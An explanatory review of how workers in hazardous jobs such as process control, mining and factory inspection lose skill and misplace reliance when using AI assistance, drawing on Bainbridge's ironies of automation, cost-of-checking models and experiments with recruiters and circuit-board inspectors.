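# Skill erosion and misplaced reliance among workers using AI assistance in hazardous jobs

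## AI assistance in dangerous jobs and the three problems studied

AI assistance is software that detects, recommends or acts within a task for which a worker remains responsible. Workers now use it in jobs where a mistake can kill, such as running a chemical plant or moving rock in a mine. Employers keep people in these jobs partly to monitor the software and correct or stop it when needed, which is usually called human oversight.

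Three problems can undermine AI assistance in dangerous jobs. Workers may stop checking the assistance. They may lose the skill to do the job without it, or never learn that skill. They may also be mistaken about which mode a machine is in or who is controlling it. Psychologists and engineers studied these problems in autopilots, alarms and plant controllers that followed fixed rules, well before machine learning reached the workplace. The word "automation" on its own is best kept for those older systems.

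### Four uses, and the work left to the person

A control-room operator watches a chemical process on screens and steps in when something drifts. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant with an AI recommender added to the operator's panel. Operators without the recommender have an alarm list and must work through the procedures on a screen. Operators with it also see a suggestion box, which shows the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounds and a short version of the procedure. An operator who agrees acknowledges the suggestion and carries out the steps. The software has taken over the diagnosis, but the operator still has to judge whether it is right before acting on it.

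*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) analyses such systems using a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The recommender gathers the relevant information and turns it into possible solutions, and it can also do part of the deciding. The operator then has no separate phase of judgment, which the paper links to people's tendency to overrely on the suggestion. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to acting.

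Image inspection divides the work differently. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, lists inspecting worksites for risks and forgotten objects among automated tasks. Typically, a camera takes the pictures, the software draws a box around an unguarded edge or a cracked weld, and the inspector confirms or dismisses each box. The inspector must also search the rest of the picture, because a defect the software misses has no box.

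A semi-autonomous bulldozer also does some of the work itself. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) describes a workstation from which one operator supervises up to four dozers. The operator assigns a dozer to a strip of ground and does the first push by remote control. The dozer then repeats the push on its own until it finishes the job or completes 12 passes, after which the operator must reconnect. The supervisor's job is mostly choosing where to look, because four camera views of the selected dozer fill the main screen and a small side panel shows two views of each of the others.

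In logistics, routing software proposes the order of stops and the roads between them, and the lorry driver judges whether those roads are suitable given the vehicle's height, the load and the weather. Driving assistance keeps the lorry in its lane and maintains its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system reaches its limits. Warehouse staff have to work safely around guided vehicles that move material, which are also on EU-OSHA's list.

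### How common it is

Official surveys count firms and include any use of AI, so they give only a rough idea of how many workers in dangerous jobs have it. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, is a telephone survey of 3,503 British businesses conducted between January and April 2026. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports that 32% used AI, up from 16% a year earlier. Administration was the most common use, and only 14% of businesses rated AI tools as highly or critically important to their operations. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the months around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

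Industries with physical hazards mostly trail others in AI use. According to Eurostat figures in data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, 20.0% of EU firms used AI in 2025. The share was 34% in electricity and utilities, but generally below 12% in construction and transport. Manufacturing ranks in the lower half of US sectors for AI use, according to census data in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

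Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that 1,070 autonomous haul trucks were operating worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. The total had grown by 39% in a year, and they cite a forecast that it would exceed 1,800 by the end of 2025.

### Checking, skill and modes

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant. One example is a dozer supervisor who, after watching three machines run smoothly all morning, hardly glances at the side panel while an excavator works nearby. But someone who seldom checks a system that almost never fails may be dividing attention sensibly, so researchers must work out how much checking the failures warrant before they can call a low rate of checking complacent.

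Automation bias means using a system's output in place of one's own search for evidence. Suppose the suggestion box in the control room indicates a blocked valve, and the operator starts the procedure for blocked valves without looking at a flow reading that contradicts the suggestion. The operator is busy and attentive, but errs by relying on one source instead of checking the others.

Both weaken situation awareness, which is knowing the present state of a process, what it means and what it will do next. Human-factors researchers treat these as three levels, called perception, comprehension and projection. For the dozer supervisor, perception is noticing the excavator in a camera view, comprehension is understanding that it stands in a strip where a dozer is working, and projection is foreseeing that the dozer will reverse into it. If perception fails, the other two fail as well, and a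 supervisor can miss something even when it is on a screen. When a dozer did hit an excavator in New South Wales in 2019, the supervisor had the camera views but was tracing a fault on another machine.

Skill erosion, or deskilling, is the loss of an ability a worker once had, because the assistance now does the task. An experienced lorry driver who has followed routing software for years may no longer be able to plan a day's deliveries when the software fails. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that manual skills deteriorate without practice, but add that whether this matters depends on whether the operation ever returns to manual control. The dozer operator keeps some practice by doing the first push of each job by hand, while an inspector who only confirms boxes may get very little.

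Failure to acquire a skill differs from erosion because the worker never had the skill. A recruit whose first job is at the remote workstation may never learn what a dozer feels like when it starts to slip. To detect erosion, a researcher needs a measure of the same worker's earlier ability, but detecting failure to acquire a skill requires a comparison with similar people who trained without the assistance.

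Mode confusion is acting on a false belief about which mode a machine is in or who is controlling it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a blast-hole drill that a remote operator runs with a wireless Xbox controller. The same controls do different things in drill mode, set-up mode and propel mode. An operator who believes the rig is in set-up mode when it is in propel mode could drive the whole rig while meaning to adjust one part of it. This can happen even to a highly skilled operator who is watching closely.

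These problems can occur separately. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a single failure of judgment from overdependence, the long-run habit of letting the system replace one's own judgment and learning. Either can arise without the other, and either can lead to deskilling. A worker could therefore check every suggestion and still become less able to produce an answer unaided. One hypothesis linking the problems to the degree of automation is that as a machine does more of a task, performance improves in routine conditions but gets worse when the machine fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the tallest trees fall hardest.

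### Counting misplaced reliance

Reliance is misplaced when it does not match how good the assistance is. Each piece of advice is either right or wrong, and the worker either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Worker accepts | Worker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance (*a*) | Underreliance (*b*) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance (*c*) | Appropriate rejection (*d*) |

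The letters stand for the number of cases in each cell. The two rates have different denominators:

- Overreliance rate = *c* / (*c* + *d*), the share of wrong advice that the worker accepts.
- Underreliance rate = *b* / (*a* + *b*), the share of right advice that the worker rejects.

Suppose a recommender makes 200 suggestions and 180 are right. The worker rejects 9 of the right suggestions, an underreliance rate of 5%, and accepts 12 of the 20 wrong ones, an overreliance rate of 60%. The high overreliance rate would not show in a single score for appropriate responses. The worker would score 179 out of 200, for accepting 171 right suggestions and rejecting 8 wrong ones, and a colleague who accepted everything unread would score 180.

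The example also shows how hard it is to measure overreliance when the assistance is good. With only 20 wrong suggestions, the 95% confidence interval around that 60% runs from roughly 39% to 78%. Experimenters can plant extra errors to narrow this interval, but participants are then working with a worse system than they would use on the job, and they may well check it more.

The absence of a warning also has to count as advice. When inspection software leaves a cracked weld unmarked, it has in effect classed the weld as sound, and an inspector who looks no further has accepted a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often describe overreliance as an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong output. In dangerous work, an error of omission, in which both the software and the worker miss a fault, can do just as much damage.

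Underreliance often follows a run of false or trivial alarms. At the Northparkes mine, operators of semi-autonomous underground loaders had to acknowledge so many unimportant fault messages that at least one operator reportedly failed to react to a critical one.

The table also doesn't show whether wrong advice caused a mistake, since the worker might have made the same mistake alone. Some experiments therefore record the worker's answer before showing the advice, then count how often the worker switches. The rates don't measure trust either. Ibrahim and colleagues treat trust as a state of mind and reliance as an action, influenced by trust and by other pressures, such as saving time or reducing workload. For example, an inspector on a fast line may distrust the software but accept its output anyway.

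### Where errors injure people

An office worker who accepts a faulty summary can often correct it the next day, but a control-room operator who accepts a faulty diagnosis may have only minutes, and nobody can reverse a death. According to the trade publication HSE Review, nearly 3,300 people died at work in the EU in 2022, almost a quarter of them in construction. The error also often harms someone other than the person who made it, such as the excavator driver behind the dozer. Ibrahim and colleagues mention an argument that losing a narrow skill, like fast mental arithmetic, is tolerable when the tool is very reliable and errors do little harm. Hazardous work doesn't meet the second condition, so a great deal depends on the tool's reliability.

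A high overreliance rate can coexist with fewer injuries. Suppose an inspector working alone misses 8% of hazards. The software misses 2%, and the inspector, who has come to trust it, catches only three in ten of those. Counting only the hazards the software misses, the overreliance rate is 70%, yet the inspector and software together miss just 1.4% of all hazards. Now suppose the inspector's own skill declines until they miss 15% of hazards on days without the software. The software would have to be unavailable almost half the time before the overall miss rate exceeded the original 8%. This arithmetic treats all hazards as equal, which they are not. If the software tends to miss the rare lethal ones, or to fail during an emergency, using it could lead to more injuries.

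Assistance can also reduce harm by moving people away from danger, regardless of its effect on their judgment. A dozer supervisor in an office no longer sits in a vibrating cab on an unstable stockpile. At BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, the rate of haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years spanning the introduction of autonomous trucks, although a before-and-after comparison at one site cannot separate the trucks' effect from that of other changes. But some of the risk moves to other people. Workers who maintain or repair robots may face new dangers from unpredictable movements and system failures, according to HSE Review's *How AI and digitalisation are revolutionising health and safety*.

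### Older automation, newer AI and the kinds of evidence

Much of the vocabulary, and most of what researchers know about complacency and mode confusion, comes from studies of automation. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the pairing of overreliance with underreliance to a 1997 typology from Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse. Mining equipment is hard to classify as either automation or AI. The semi-autonomous dozer heads for programmed GPS coordinates, which a rule-based controller can do. Evidence about AI in the stricter sense comes from studies of recommender systems, image recognition and, more recently, language models.

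Findings about how people monitor a machine that seldom fails probably apply to AI, because they concern human attention. It is less safe to apply findings about how people spot the machine's errors. A faulty sensor often gives the same kind of wrong reading each time, so operators can learn to recognize it. A language model's answer can be partly correct, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that its fluent, confident wording makes the errors hard to detect.

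Some researchers study the three problems in laboratory experiments, where volunteers do a simplified factory or building-site task. The experimenter knows which advice is wrong, so the rates above are easy to calculate. Simulator studies use a realistic control room, but usually with fewer people. Some studies measure lost skill directly by taking the assistance away and testing the skill that remains. Field studies follow warehouse staff, port workers and drivers under real time pressure, but researchers cannot ethically plant dangerous errors there. Incident records cover real collisions and injuries, but only reported ones, and they seldom include cases where a worker caught the mistake.

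## Why better assistance can weaken the person who checks it

Much of this research goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper in the engineering journal *Automatica*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

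### Bainbridge's argument

The argument begins with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate. In a process plant, for example, normal running may be automatic while the operator still handles the hardest cases, start-up and abnormal conditions. The operator must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

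Operators who take over from automation need skills they no longer get to practise. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly from one steady level to another with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. This sense of timing fades without use, so someone who has watched an automated plant for years may handle it like a beginner. They may also struggle to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last adjustment. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

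Automation also makes faults harder to diagnose. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge argues that operators develop knowledge of how a process behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now, and in manually run plants they might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who must respond quickly to a fault in an automated plant has to act on very little information.

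The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that such plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would have little chance to learn. If so, a plant's early safety record is a poor guide to its later safety, because the people who handled the early failures had manual experience that their successors lack.

Monitoring automatic control is hard because a firm installs it to do the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. The computer processes more variables than a person can follow, and faster, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training, because the daily work gives operators so little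 practice.

In the paper, Bainbridge supports her argument with earlier studies of process operators and pilots, but she does not measure how quickly skill fades or how much practice would preserve it. The argument also underlies the lumberjack effect. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the idea of irony to Bainbridge's own field and its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

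### When a check is worth its cost

A worker whose skills are intact can still have good reason to stop checking. Let *q* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss the worker bears if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of a check in time and effort. Checking pays for the worker when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The worker therefore stops checking once the error rate falls below *c* / (*d* × *L*). Suppose a check costs €2 and catches 80% of errors, and each error caught spares the worker a loss of €500. The threshold is 2 / (0.8 × 500) = 0.005, or 1 error in 200 outputs.

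| System's error rate | Wrong outputs per 100,000 | Worker checks? | Uncaught errors per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | Yes | 200 |
| 1 in 180 | 556 | Yes | 111 |
| 1 in 220 | 455 | No | 455 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | No | 100 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 20 | No | 20 |

When the system's error rate is just above the threshold of 1 in 200, the worker checks its outputs and catches four errors in five, so about 1 output in 1,000 gets through wrong. Just below the threshold, the worker stops checking and about 1 output in 200 gets through wrong, five times as many. Replacing a system that errs once in 180 outputs with one that errs once in 220 would therefore quadruple the uncaught errors. A new system that ends checking reduces uncaught errors only if it makes less than a fifth as many errors as the old one.

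At the threshold, skipping a check leaves the worker no worse off, since it saves €2 and adds €2 of expected loss. But if an uncaught error costs the firm €50,000, the firm wants checking to continue until the error rate falls to 1 in 20,000. At the worker's threshold, each skipped check saves €2 of work and adds €200 to the firm's expected losses. Between those two error rates, a worker who skips checks may be well informed and still act against the firm's interests.

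In hazardous work, *L* can include the worker's own injury. An excavator driver near an automated dozer therefore has a strong reason to watch it. A supervisor in an office risks a reprimand or a guilty conscience rather than injury, so moving people out of danger may also weaken their reason to check.

A firm could try to close the gap by making more of the worker's pay depend on catching errors, but the required *L* doubles each time the error rate halves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version for people who review AI output. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*q*. Under any pay rule based only on accuracy, however elaborate, that expected pay grows without limit as errors become rarer. The result extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard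 Cachon. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm might respond by delaying adoption of the better system, accepting occasional failures, or deliberately choosing a less reliable system.

Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying workers a bonus for each one they catch, so that the reward no longer depends on how often the system fails on its own. Bainbridge warned against something similar in 1983, arguing that operators would stop trusting a computer with an artificially raised failure rate.

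The fivefold jump depends on checking being all or nothing. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), the worker chooses how long to check, and each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and does 600 minutes' worth of damage if missed. Checking is then not worthwhile below an error rate of about 0.85%. A worker who knows the error rate would spend about 12 minutes checking a draft if 10% of drafts are wrong, and about 4 minutes if 2% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an uncaught error. As the system improves, the worker spends less time checking and quality stays the same until the error rate falls below the threshold, after which quality improves too.

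That holds only if the worker estimates the error rate correctly. In the same example, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes a draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the damage is counted (for error rates above about 8.5%). Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*. In their model, a better AI improves the joint result when people judge its ability accurately, but can worsen the result over some range when they overestimate that ability.

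Lijo also tested the predictions using AI models as the reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The models checked more when told that errors were more common, but they switched between checking and not checking instead of adjusting by degrees. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the models checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when told the truth, and they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

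Some evidence suggests that people also weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five online experiments in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanation was easier to check, and also when a correct answer paid more. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who were paid for accuracy asked for AI advice less and overrode it more often. Experiments that held people accountable for their errors produced similar results.

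### What lost practice does to the threshold

So far *d* has stayed at 0.8, but Bainbridge's argument implies that it falls as workers lose practice. If it drops to 0.4, the worker's threshold becomes 2 / (0.4 × 500) = 0.01, so the worker stops checking when the error rate falls below 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 200. With a system that errs once in 150 outputs, a practised worker would check and miss 133 errors per 100,000 outputs, while a worker out of practice would not check and would let all 667 through.

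The two effects can reinforce each other. Suppose a system improves to 1 error in 250, the worker stops checking, and the skill fades. Then the plant changes its raw material and the error rate goes back up to 1 in 150. The worker would once have started checking again at that rate, but now a check catches too few errors to be worth the €2. The firm's threshold also rises, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, which weakens its own case for paying for checks.

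An organisation may let its reviewers' skill fade even when it foresees the loss. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses an automated checker alongside human reviewers and decides how much practice to fund for them. In the paper's numerical illustration, an organisation with the least informative checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the most informative checker, the organisation detects 99.3% while the checker works, but it funds no routine practice, and detection falls to 21.5% at the first failure. Retraining starts at once, and the gap narrows to 6 percentage points within ten periods. These figures are calculated from the model and depend on assumptions about how fast skill fades and returns.

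*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant. It assumes that they learn only from cases the AI gets wrong. If they learn and forget at equal rates, the share is 91% when the AI fails in 10% of cases and 99% when it fails in 1%, which would defeat most of the purpose of having the AI. However, if checking a correct output teaches as much as catching a wrong one, the share is 50% at any error rate. The required share therefore depends heavily on whether people learn anything from confirming correct advice, which the formula cannot determine.

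### Attention and trust

Checking can also lapse without the worker deciding that it isn't worthwhile. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, as showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. In the model, *d* falls during the shift even though the worker still means to check, and a larger *L* does little to prevent it. The half-hour figure comes from watching for rare signals, so it may not apply to an inspector who has a new box to confirm every few seconds, even if real faults are just as rare.

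Requiring people to monitor a system doesn't necessarily make them pay attention. Plants traditionally required operators to log instrument readings, and Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without taking in what they are. Automatic alarms can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails.

Trust may also grow over long runs without a failure. Bainbridge expected operators to monitor poorly once the automation had worked acceptably for a long time. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether AI-generated answers were true. Those who saw an explanation written by a language model relied on the AI more, trusted it more and were worse at detecting its errors. The paper suggests a possible loop in which people who accept more answers infer that the AI is accurate, trust it more and scrutinise it less, but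 the experiment did not test this directly.

Finding no errors in a series of checks is often weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. If a system errs once in 100 outputs and each check catches 80% of errors, a worker who checks 200 outputs has a one in five chance of finding nothing wrong. By a standard rule that Lijo uses, it takes about 600 thoroughly audited, error-free outputs to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 200, and about 60,000 to be as confident that it is below the firm's threshold of 1 in 20,000. Unchecked outputs don't count towards either total, though they probably increase the worker's trust.

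Within the same group of AI users, some lapses in checking can be deliberate and others unnoticed. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users said they checked less when the stakes were low or time was short. Some described this as a choice, while others had not noticed they were doing it. One participant found that the AI had cited an article that did not exist, and said the failure "snapped me out of it". Interviews will tend to miss lapses that users never discovered.

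The explanations differ on what should get workers to check again. If workers skip checks because they judge them not worth the effort, higher stakes or easier checks should help. If their attention drifts, shorter periods of monitoring should help more. If they trust the system too much, seeing it fail should lead them to check more.

### An experiment with recruiters

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, directly tested the prediction that better AI lowers effort, although in an office job. It begins with a formal model in which accuracy dips at intermediate levels of AI quality. People do the work themselves when the AI is useless and don't need to when it is perfect, but in between they accept advice that is sometimes wrong.

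Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform to screen 44 CVs each for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. The applicants came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so each CV had a correct answer. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned them to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them which in the instructions. The first 12 CVs were practice with feedback, 8 of them with the AI, and the other 32 counted. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check from the analysis.

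| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Seconds per CV | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

The figures for the AI groups are estimates adjusted for recruiters' characteristics. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent much longer on each CV than those with the 85% tool, and the difference was far too large to attribute to chance. This supports the prediction about effort, but the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of a CV did not differ significantly. Recruiters with the 85% tool also took about as long as those with no AI, so the difference in time seems to come more from the worse tool raising effort above the usual level than from the better tool lowering it.

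The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). A second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, favoured the 75% tool by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, with *p* between 0.05 and 0.06. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", but that description fits the time results better than the accuracy results.

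Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate tool would have done better to follow it every time. They rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations, and since only about 15 were wrong, at least 11 of the rejections were underreliance. Collins also notes that the instructions for the two tools differed in wording as well as numbers. They said the better tool performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other performed "well" and made "some". The wording might explain part of the effect.

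Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar drop in effort in an online fact-checking experiment when the AI gave a confident assessment. This drop did little damage to accuracy, and showing people the AI's full assessment was still better than withholding some of it. Participants gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. In both experiments, people put in less effort when the AI seemed better, but the results conflict on whether withholding information from people would improve their decisions.

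Screening CVs differs greatly from hazardous work. A wrong decision cost a recruiter perhaps 60 cents of bonus and injured nobody. The tools erred in 15% or 25% of cases, which is 30 to 50 times the 1-in-200 threshold in the example above, so the recruiters never faced the rare faults that make monitoring a plant so hard. They also knew the error rate from the start and worked for about an hour. An hour is too short to develop the trust that builds over months without a failure, or for an experienced worker to lose a skill.

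## Experiments with simulated factory and building-site tasks

Unlike Dell'Acqua's recruiters, a factory inspector usually has to guess a machine's error rate from experience, and may see hundreds of correct results before the first wrong one. Researchers can reproduce these conditions in a laboratory with pictures of products and a machine whose mistakes they have planned.

### Circuit boards that a robot had already checked

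Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people working with a robot show social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone.

The researchers recruited 44 students and gave each of them 320 pictures of circuit boards to search for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures contained 96 defects. Each picture stayed blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, so they could record how much of a board each student had uncovered and how long it took.

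One group worked alone. The other group received the boards after Panda, an industrial robot arm, had apparently inspected them and marked the defects in red. This group was told to find any defects the robot had missed and remove any wrong marks. The researchers had planned the marks themselves and staged the inspection by having the arm pause over trays of boards, as if taking photographs, while participants watched. In the first three blocks of 80 pictures, the marks covered all 72 defects. In the last block they left out 5 of 24, so the robot appeared to find 94.8% of defects overall. The task took about 90 minutes, and nobody received feedback.

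The researchers excluded two people from the robot group, which left 42 participants. Of the five unmarked defects, people working alone found 4.23 on average and people working after the robot found 3.30. The robot group therefore missed 34% of these defects, which is its overreliance rate. But people working alone missed 15%, so only about 19 percentage points of that rate can come from working with the robot.

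The evidence for a gap is reasonable but not strong. Cymek and colleagues report *p* = 0.029 and a medium-sized effect (*r* = 0.29). The *p*-value appears to be one-sided, since their *Z* of −1.83 would give about 0.07 in a two-sided test. Their means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly 0.1 to 1.8 defects out of five. Results also varied more in the robot group, which suggests that some people in it found as many defects as anyone working alone, while others missed most of the five.

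### Looking without noticing

Both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture, although Cymek and colleagues had predicted that the robot group would search less. Both also sped up by about the same amount, from 19 seconds a picture at the start to 11 by the end. In a questionnaire afterwards, both groups said they had tried hard, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task.

To find a defect, an inspector has to bring the right spot into view and then compare it with a sound board. Mouse movements showed only the first step. The researchers' explanation is that people in the robot group kept moving the square over the boards but compared less carefully, because three blocks of perfect marks had given them no reason to expect an error.

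Cymek and colleagues point to two earlier studies in which people also looked at information without noticing a problem. In a 2012 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, people opened the information that would have revealed an automated aid's mistake, but they missed the mistake and did not know afterwards what the information had been. In a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, most pilots looked at the display of the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

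Part of the gap between the groups in the circuit-board experiment may reflect a failure to acquire skill. People working alone had found about 19 defects in every block, so they had plenty of practice by the last one. People in the robot group had seen every defect marked in red and had hardly ever needed to spot one themselves. They may have been less able to find an unmarked defect as well as less attentive. A final block without the robot would have helped to separate the two explanations.

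To detect the problem under either explanation, a factory would need to know which defects its inspectors miss. Recording how long they spend on each item or how much of it they view would not be enough.

The loss of effort can be easier to see when the partner is a person. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second checkers saw that the first made almost no errors, they checked less and less often and missed more defects than people who checked alone. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system also made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so two people together did no better than one. The loss disappeared when people sharing the job expected feedback on their individual performance.

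Not every experiment has found that people perform worse with a robot partner. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls and found no difference in speed or errors whether they worked alone, with a human partner or with a robot. But the task required little searching, so a lapse of attention might not have affected the results.

Students who know they are in an experiment probably try harder than inspectors do during a routine week. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Onnasch says that the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in long shifts with little monitoring or feedback. A ninety-minute laboratory session cannot test this claim, and Cymek says in the same article that researchers need to test their assumptions with skilled workers in real workplaces.

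### What a second check is worth

The figures from the circuit-board experiment make it possible to estimate how much a person adds by checking after a robot. A defect gets past both only if the robot misses it and the person then misses it too:

pair's miss rate = robot's miss rate × person's miss rate on the defects the robot missed

The robot missed 5 of 96 defects. People missed 15.4% of those five when working alone and 34% when working after the robot.

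| Who inspects | Share of defects missed | Missed per 10,000 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 15.4% | 1,540 |
| Robot alone | 5.2% | 521 |
| Robot, then a person who checks as the students did | 1.8% | 177 |
| Robot, then a person who checks as well as when alone | 0.8% | 80 |

Lower attention more than doubles the number of defects that both the person and the robot miss. Even so, the pair misses only about a ninth as many defects as a person alone, and the person still catches two thirds of those the robot misses. If people stayed this inattentive, the robot would have to miss about 45% of defects before the pair did worse than a person alone.

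The calculation assumes that people never remove a correct mark. It also treats 5 in 96 as the robot's lasting error rate, although all five misses came in the last quarter of the session. In that quarter, the robot missed 21% of defects and the pair missed 7%.

The assumption most likely to fail in a real factory is that people can find the defects the machine misses as easily as the rest. The researchers chose the five unmarked defects, and people working alone found them about as often as the others. A real camera system is more likely to miss faint scratches, which are also hard for people to see. If even attentive inspectors caught only half of the defects the machine missed, the inspector and machine together would miss 2.6% of defects rather than 0.8%.

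*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses the same kind of multiplication to argue that an AI with modest accuracy can make a workplace much safer. In one example, a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%. If their errors are only weakly related, both miss a hazard about 6% of the time (20% × 30%). But the 80% is for a person working without assistance. If having the AI raised that person's miss rate in the same proportion as in the circuit-board experiment, it would go from 20% to 44%, and the two together would miss 13% of hazards. That is still better than 20%, but only about half the expected improvement. The paper argues for an AI that audits alongside the person rather than one that takes over part of the work, which might avoid some of the loss.

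### Experienced inspectors who overruled good advice

Experienced workers doing a similar job mostly made the opposite error. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. The 48 workers in the final sample averaged nearly 14 years' experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, by looking at pictures. An AI gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often.

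Half the workers, chosen at random, saw only the score. The others also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas. The heatmap was meant to prevent overreliance, so it belongs with the later trials of such remedies. The board counts below are calculated from the paper's average rates.

| | Defective boards approved (of 28) | Sound boards rejected (of 172) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 | 3 |
| Workers with the score only | 5 | 8 |
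| Workers with the score and heatmap | 2 | 1 |

Workers who saw only the score made about 13 errors each, while the AI made 5, so they would have done better to follow it every time. They accepted 13.6% of its wrong outputs (overreliance) and rejected 6.5% of its correct ones (underreliance). Underreliance caused far more errors because the AI was right about 195 boards and wrong about only 5. Workers averaged nearly 13 errors from rejecting correct outputs and less than one from accepting wrong ones.

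Underreliance accounts for about 95% of the errors here, even though its rate is low. In the first section's example, the overreliance rate was high but barely affected the worker's overall score.

The Siemens workers may have overruled the AI more readily than the Berlin students because they knew the products. But the AI's errors also came in random order from the start, so the workers, unlike the students, didn't first see a long run of perfect results. A score is also more open to interpretation than a red mark, and a worker might reasonably read 85 out of 100 as "probably fine". The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the score alone made the workers better or worse than usual.

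### Why alarms lose their force

Only about 1 in 10 defects the Siemens AI flagged was a false alarm. The proportion can easily be much higher on a building site, because real hazards are rare compared with the number of scenes a camera examines.

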